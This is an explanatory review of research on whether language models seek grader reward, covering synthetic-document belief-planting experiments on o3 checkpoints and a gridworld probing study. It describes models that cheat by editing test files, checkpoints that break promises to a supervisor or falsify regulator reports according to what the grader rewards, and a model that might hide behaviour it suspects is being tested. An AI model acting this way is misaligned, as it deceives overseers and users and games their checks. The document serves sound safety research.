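Højmark and colleagues wanted to tell whether a model aims to do what users or developers want or what the grader rewards. They call the second goal *reward-seeking* and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers used training to change the model's beliefs while keeping the prompt the same.

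They used *synthetic document finetuning*, which teaches a model a false claim by training it on invented texts that treat the claim as true. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model extract facts from the description and expand them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
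3. Train a copy of the model under study to predict the text of these documents.
4. Give the copy ordinary tasks that do not mention the claim, and record what it does.

The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers. None was meant to show an AI system following the grader's preference, because the model could then have copied that behaviour without caring about the grader.

Teaching a model one belief at a time didn't work, because a new belief about one party can change the model's beliefs about another. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law that required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want the company to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to serve users could infer that users like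 whatever the grader rewards.

They therefore taught each copy two beliefs at once and set them against each other. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and another party D prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of answers that have the feature, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

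Suppose that 70% of the first copy's programs and 20% of the second copy's have the feature. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model had a fixed preference for the feature, both copies would include it equally often and the gap would be zero. If the model followed D, the gap would be negative.

Most of the experiments used three coding style choices that nobody has much reason to care about: double or single quotation marks, a compact or a longer way of building lists, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The parties were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law was a control, because a model has no obvious reason to give it much weight when writing code. The researchers also matched the documents about the different parties in number, total length and tone.

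### Trying the method on models with known goals

Nobody knew the right answer for o3 in advance, so Højmark and colleagues first applied the method to models whose goals they had tried to set by training. They tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the correct party for all three. For example, when they set the grader against users on the list-building feature, the model trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points.

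The results for the model trained to please users were less clear. On three of the four sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over the user. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the method, partly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they tuned it, and the tuning did move it towards the user. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. The method is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same model that have been given the same documents.

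A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their programs. For the list-building feature on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the Kimi model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

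Cheating is still different from reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), written by a co-author of the study, illustrates this with a boat in a video game. The boat spins in circles to collect points, which its designers did not intend, but it has no concept of a grader and so cannot be seeking the grader's approval. Conversely, a programming model may see that it could cheat, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the task properly. Such a model behaves as intended only because of what it believes about the grader, and counting its bad actions would not reveal this.

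### Coding style across o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints* of o3, versions of the model saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run trained capabilities but included no safety training, so these are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

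Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. In the pairings without it, such as users against leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. These pairings are the study's most useful control, because their gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents or following authorities.

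The growth was clear for short programming tasks and for a task involving a promise, but on two other main sets of tasks it was smaller, and in some pairings uncertain or slightly negative. Højmark and colleagues do not know whether this is because the copies recalled the documents less often on those tasks or because the tasks prompt less thought about graders.

### Promises kept and broken

Style is convenient to measure because it doesn't matter, but the researchers also wanted to know whether honesty depends on beliefs about the grader. They wrote new documents for an early and a late checkpoint. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped.

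They then gave the copies a programming task that requires a certain editing tool. To obtain the necessary access rights, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. The four simplest rules a model might follow predict different combinations of behaviour.

| Rule | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
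|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Please the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| Finish the task regardless | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Keep promises regardless | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| **Early checkpoint: promises broken** | **40%** | **24%** |
| **Late checkpoint: promises broken** | **87%** | **9%** |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher in the first condition than in the second. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high.

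These figures narrow the candidates if we assume that every run follows exactly one of the four rules and that the mix of rules is the same in both conditions. In the late checkpoint's first condition, "please the grader" and "finish regardless" must together account for 87% of runs. In the second, "please the leadership" and "finish regardless" must together account for 9%. "Finish regardless" can therefore cover at most 9% of runs, which leaves between 78% and 87% for "please the grader". The same calculation for the early checkpoint gives "please the grader" between 16% and 40%. "Keep promises regardless" falls from at least 36% of runs at the early checkpoint to at most 13% at the late one. A real model may weigh several considerations in one run, so these ranges don't measure anything inside it. They do show why two conditions are much more informative than one, because the 87% alone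 could come from a model that pleases its grader or from one that always finishes the job.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It considers whether the task might be testing for that, decides that the grader probably just runs tests on the code, and breaks its promise. The transcript fits the figures well, but Højmark and colleagues say they picked it out, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

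The unmodified late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions, perhaps because so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

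### What the gap can and cannot show

If the documents changed only the model's beliefs about the grader and the leadership, the difference between the two copies shows that those beliefs affected the late checkpoint's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a model's own account of its reasons. Højmark and colleagues also correctly predicted from the results on coding style that the later checkpoint's honesty would depend more on the grader. The intentional stance requires this kind of successful prediction in a new situation.

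The assumption about the documents is hard to verify. Training on 9,200 of them produces a new model, and the researchers did not broadly compare the new models with the originals on unrelated tasks. Some documents may also have been more believable or vivid than others, but that cannot easily explain why the gap grew during training, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the change. However, the honesty experiment compared only the grader with the leadership, so it lacks the control pairings that make the result on style convincing.

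The rate for each condition comes from a single training run. To see how much chance matters, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, and the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. The true variation could be larger, because the samples shared more than four fifths of their documents and the training recipe was older. It would have to be far larger to explain the 78-point gap, but less so to explain the early checkpoint's 16-point gap.

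Højmark and colleagues chose training over prompting mainly to keep models from disbelieving the documents. They searched the transcripts for signs that models doubted their new beliefs and found no clear cases. A model may still suspect that the task is a test, as the late checkpoint briefly did. But their definition of a grader includes both the scorer of a test and a monitor in everyday use, so a model that keeps its promise because it suspects a test of honesty is still seeking reward in their sense. Such suspicions would tend to shrink the measured gap, because the model would be acting on its own guess about the grader instead of the belief it was taught.

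Even a perfect measurement would be consistent with several goals. A model might value the grader's approval in itself, or it might seek approval to avoid being retrained, which would protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately do not separate these, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, and the promise task does not show whether o3 cares about anything beyond that. The researchers also admit that they may have missed an influence on the model stronger than any of the four parties they tested.

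The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. In vigji's reading, Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but the documents may instead have failed to change the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. Their evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one run of one model, so a single failure on another model doesn't refute it, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

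### Why more varied training may not help

In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in a few training levels was enough for training to penalise the proxy goal. But training can only penalise behaviour that the grader scores badly, and a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's scores will never behave that way. Training therefore can't separate reward-seeking from the intended goal, however varied the tasks are.

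More varied training might even make the problem worse. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

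Suppose there is enough compute for 1,000 training episodes, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 100 episodes, or in only 10 if there are 100 kinds of task. Reward-seeking, which means asking "what would the grader reward here?", can be reinforced in all 1,000 episodes in both cases. A general strategy that is rare at the start can therefore overtake narrow tricks if the training is varied enough. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, found this pattern in a simplified mathematical model. The less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to dominate, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability.

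This argument also applies to any other general strategy, including working out what the user wants and doing it. Where graders reward what users want, that strategy succeeds as widely as reward-seeking does. The prediction therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general strategies. Which one the model learns would depend on how often graders and users disagree and on which strategy it tends towards at the start. The o3 results do not test the prediction directly, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they received, and nobody compared them with a run on less varied tasks.

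### A key that opens nothing

Another approach is to look for beliefs inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model receives a text version of a whole grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if it were trying to reach the goal but found some grids hard. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance.

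In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The second figure is less striking than it sounds because the model made the best available move 97.2% of the time, so the 75% is a share of only the remaining 2.8% of moves. Some of those mistakes would have gone towards the key by chance. In an open grid, a random step brings the agent closer to a given square up to half the time, and the share among mistakes depends on where the key lies. Counting mistakes towards the same square in identical grids without a key would show how much of the 75% the key explains.

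Arghal and colleagues did use such a control in a third version, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's paths changed a good deal when the key was present.

Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor. They suggest that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and does not always suppress the association when the task makes it irrelevant. "Get the key" predicts the model's behaviour poorly, failing in 83% of the runs without a door. "Reach the goal square" predicts nearly every move in those runs, and adding a weak preference for keys improves the prediction of the few mistakes and of the choice between equal paths. The agent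 in the keys-and-chests game, by contrast, went out of its way to collect every key.

But a weak preference would look similar. An agent that liked keys a little would take one when doing so added no steps, and usually leave it when it required a detour. The model's beliefs could also explain the behaviour. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, and a model uncertain about the grid might fetch a key in case it met a door. Further tests could distinguish these explanations. If the instructions stated that no grid contained a door, a model that took keys as a precaution should stop, while one that liked keys should continue. If the key lay one, two or four steps off the path, a model that liked keys should take it steadily less often as the detour grew. If the behaviour came from an association with games, it might depend more on whether the object was called a key.

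### Reading the model's map

Some of the model's mistakes might be sensible if it has a mistaken picture of the grid. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate network that recovers information from the model's internal activations. From the activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing, and it was right about 70% of the time. The recovered maps were blurred, with several squares marked as the goal, but even on the largest grids the best guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two squares from the true position.

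The researchers then worked out the best moves on each recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, a distinction that is hard to draw from behaviour alone.

The evidence that the model acts on the recovered map is mixed. If it does, the map should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does, but it predicted them slightly worse. On the smallest grids, 90.1% of moves were right according to the recovered map and 97.3% according to the real one. Arghal and colleagues think that forcing the map to show only one position each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the recovered maps predicted moves better than the real grid did.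 But each extra position also gives more moves a chance to count as right, so an improvement was likely in any case.

The probe can recover a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, but it is unclear whether the model uses that map to choose its moves. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only if they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. By contrast, in the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, changing one activation was enough to redirect the mouse.

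### A warning from ape-language research

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers may repeat these mistakes. Herbert Terrace, who had led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, made the best-known correction to the ape research. He reviewed the project's videotapes and found that many of Nim's apparent sentences followed prompts from his teachers.

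Terrace could interpret Nim's signs by checking what had happened just before each one, without looking inside Nim's head. A language model that writes about its grader may also be responding to something in the prompt, and a few vivid transcripts cannot rule this out. The same caution applies to the transcripts in which o3 talks about graders, which Højmark and colleagues themselves label as cherry-picked, and to any reading of the 17% as a desire for keys.

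It applies less to the main results of the o3 study, which have several of the features that the ape studies often lacked. The researchers defined reward-seeking by how behaviour changes with belief, so a model can write a lot about graders and still not count as reward-seeking. They gave both copies the same tasks, included parties that should have had little influence, and tried the method on models with known goals. They also limit their conclusion to particular kinds of task, because they treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not another.

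Højmark and colleagues' answer to test awareness is more provisional, because it relies on models accepting what they learn from invented documents, and the researchers doubt that this will last. A more capable model might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide the behaviour the belief was meant to reveal. The two copies would then behave alike, just as they would if the model did not care about the grader.
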